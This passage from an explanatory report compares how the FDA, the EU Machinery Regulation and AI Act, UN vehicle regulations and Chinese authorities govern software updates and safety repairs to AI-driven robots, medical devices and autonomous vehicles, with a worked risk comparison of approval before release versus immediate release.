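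Other makers have used their plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. It also had to perform at least as well as the previous version in subgroups of patients. Fibresolve only gives doctors information, so a bad update would be easier to contain than a bad update to software that moves a robot arm.

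*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, had such a plan. Part of the reason may be that FDA finished its guidance only in December 2024, two-thirds of the way through that period. The study's researchers called the low number a possible "missed opportunity" and suspected there were barriers that nobody had identified.

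The plans are also of limited use for repairs, because a maker can list a change only if it foresees the need for it, and dangerous faults are often ones that nobody foresaw. A 2024 FDA draft would extend the plans to all medical devices, but FDA had not finalized it when it published its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The FDA Group, a consultancy, seems to count changes that address safety issues or recalls among those that don't suit a plan. A plan can still help with familiar faults, like the smoke in the example, where the maker knows it will need to retrain the model but not exactly when.

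FDA is also revising its advice on surgical robots more generally. It issued draft guidance in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*) and scheduled a two-day workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots, starting on 2 December.

### Factory robots under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces a directive from 2006. It covers factory arms, warehouse robots and humanoids used at work, but not road vehicles or aircraft. It applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but a correction changed the date, according to IBF Solutions.

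Most makers of machinery can assess their own products. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor, and two of them involve machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and the other is machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions.

This requirement applies only to safety functions. A learned policy that decides how to grip a cup normally has no safety function, but a learned system that stops the arm when a person comes near does. Once an outside assessor has certified a safety function, the assessor must approve any change to it that could affect compliance. A maker can therefore repair a robot's grip at once but may have to wait for approval to repair its detection of people, even though that repair is likely to be more urgent.

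The word "self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning while in use. It may not cover a model that the maker trained once and then froze, though such a model can make the same kinds of mistake.

The Regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must record data about its safety decisions, which the maker keeps for a year. This data and the five-year log of software versions would help investigators find out which program was running before an accident. NHTSA had to ask Waymo for this information about its school-bus incidents.

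Owners often alter machines after buying them, which the old directive did not address. The new Regulation introduces the term "substantial modification" for a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must assess the machine again. The 2021 proposal's definition, given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2021), depended on whether the change affected compliance with the safety requirements and did not mention protective devices.

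For example, a warehouse company might install its own control policy, which swings the robot's arm across a walkway. The change is substantial if keeping people safe requires the company to add a light barrier and connect it to the safety controller. Retraining the robot's grip is not a substantial change if the arm stays within its previous speed and workspace. Updates that the maker planned do not count as substantial either. Excluding them speeds up repairs, but leaves the maker to judge most changes to learned behaviour on its own.

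### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of "high-risk" AI systems who have reason to think a system breaks the rules must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. If the system endangers people, the provider must also investigate and inform the authorities. For a connected robot, disabling is the quickest of these measures because the provider can do it remotely.

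The Act also protects evidence after a serious incident. The provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Notifying them takes little time, and the original software may be the best evidence of what went wrong.

In July 2026 the EU changed the dates and scope of these rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. High-risk duties for AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for the separate list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, begin on 2 December 2027.

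Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the maker of an AI safety component could have faced two overlapping sets of requirements under the original Act. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the deadline as 2 August 2028.

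The Commission has to carry over requirements that include monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The AI Act's duty to correct or disable a faulty system isn't among them, but the Machinery Regulation already obliges makers to correct, withdraw or recall machines that don't comply. The main drawback is that factory robots could spend about 18 months under the new Regulation before the AI-specific monitoring rules apply to them.

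Road vehicles and aircraft were already outside the direct high-risk rules, so the duty to correct, disable or recall will probably matter most for medical robots. A provider that substantially modifies such a robot's AI needs a new assessment unless it defined the change during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this exception to FDA's change control plans but notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider that writes only "we will retrain the model every year" can't be sure this is enough.

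### UN rules for updates and automated driving

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, writes rules that many countries use to approve vehicles before sale. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. A maker must first obtain a certificate for its update process, which must include keeping records of software versions and checking that an update suits each vehicle. If an installation fails halfway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The maker must get the vehicle's approval extended before releasing an update that affects something the authority has approved, such as braking, but can release other updates without asking the authority.

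The forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The new regulation is number 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Makers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS and show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). After deployment, they must continuously monitor how the vehicles perform in real traffic and report the results.

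A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record of the forum's March session. This approach suits software that changes every few weeks, but two national authorities may disagree about the same evidence.

S&P Global expected the rules to take effect within a month of their adoption, but January 2027 is more likely for Regulation 185 because countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation. Regulation 156 followed the same timetable after its adoption in June 2020. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which binds no country until that country writes it into its own law. The United States and China, where Waymo, Zoox and Baidu run their robotaxis, belong only to the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation,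 so they don't have to accept approvals under Regulation 185.

In May 2026, shortly before the vote, the drafters' list of open issues still included "system updates and thresholds" and how in-service monitoring would work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Thresholds matter for repairs because an authority has to decide how much an ADS can change before it needs a new approval. If the threshold is too low, every correction has to wait for a new approval, but if it is too high, a company could replace most of the driving software under an old one.

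### China's rules on updates and recalls

In China, a software repair for a safety defect is legally a recall. Since 2020 the State Administration for Market Regulation has required a maker that corrects a defect over the air to file a recall plan, just as for a mechanical repair. If the update doesn't remove the defect, or creates a new one, the maker has to recall the vehicles again. In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA had to open a recall query to examine whether Waymo's school-bus update was adequate, and could still close it without a new recall.

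The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls other updates. Carmakers file them with the ministry in advance and, since 2021, have needed its approval to add or update automated driving functions through software. In 2025 the two agencies issued a joint notice that tightened supervision of updates to connected cars. A compulsory technical standard for software updates, similar to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026.

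These rules offer more protection against a hasty update than American ones, but they require approval for the changes most likely to be urgent. Formal powers over updates also don't guarantee public explanations. Baidu, for example, had still not explained the Wuhan stoppage months later.

### Should a repair wait for approval?

The old fault can keep injuring people while a regulator reviews the repair. Suppose the fault injures someone once every 100 days on average and approval takes 90 days. If the robots keep working, the average number of injuries during the wait is 0.9. Suppose instead that the company releases the repair at once, but one update in 20 introduces a worse fault, which injures someone every five days and takes 30 days to find. The average is then 0.05 × 6, or 0.3 injuries, so immediate release is better. If one update in five were that bad, the average would be 1.2 injuries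 and waiting would be better, provided the regulator caught the bad updates.

The comparison changes if the robots stop working during the review. A parked robotaxi with a software fault hurts nobody, and the delay only loses money and inconveniences people. When Amazon waited about ten weeks to resume drone deliveries, its customers could get their shopping another way. A patient who depends on a faulty ventilator may have no alternative. Prior approval therefore suits robots whose work can pause, while a faster route is more important for machines that keep people alive.

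Approval also prevents a faulty release only if the reviewer finds the fault. Waymo's own checks missed the school-bus fault, and a government reviewer who saw the same test results could easily have missed it too. The 737 MAX had regulatory approval before its first crash. Still, approval requires a company to show its evidence to someone with no stake in the release. Zoox and Waymo did not have to do this before their repaired cars returned.

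Heavy review can also discourage repairs. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of reassessment often lead European makers to sell devices whose AI model never changes. This prevents regressions, but the model keeps its original faults and may become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. A white paper from a surgeons' society, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, warns that without well-designed change control plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements to surgical technology. Surgeons have an interest in quick updates because they want better tools, but they are also present when an update goes wrong.

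FDA's plans are the best compromise so far because the agency agrees to the test in advance and the repair doesn't have to wait. Regulators of other robots could go further and write plans that specify required behaviour instead of listing changes. A robotaxi company might agree that any new software must keep the car stopped for a school bus until the stop arm folds back, in thousands of varied simulations and a fixed number of track tests. It could then release any repair that passed, including one for a fault nobody had predicted. The repair might still damage a behaviour the agreed tests don't cover, so the company would have to send the new software to a few vehicles first, and the regulator would need the power to stop the rollout at once.
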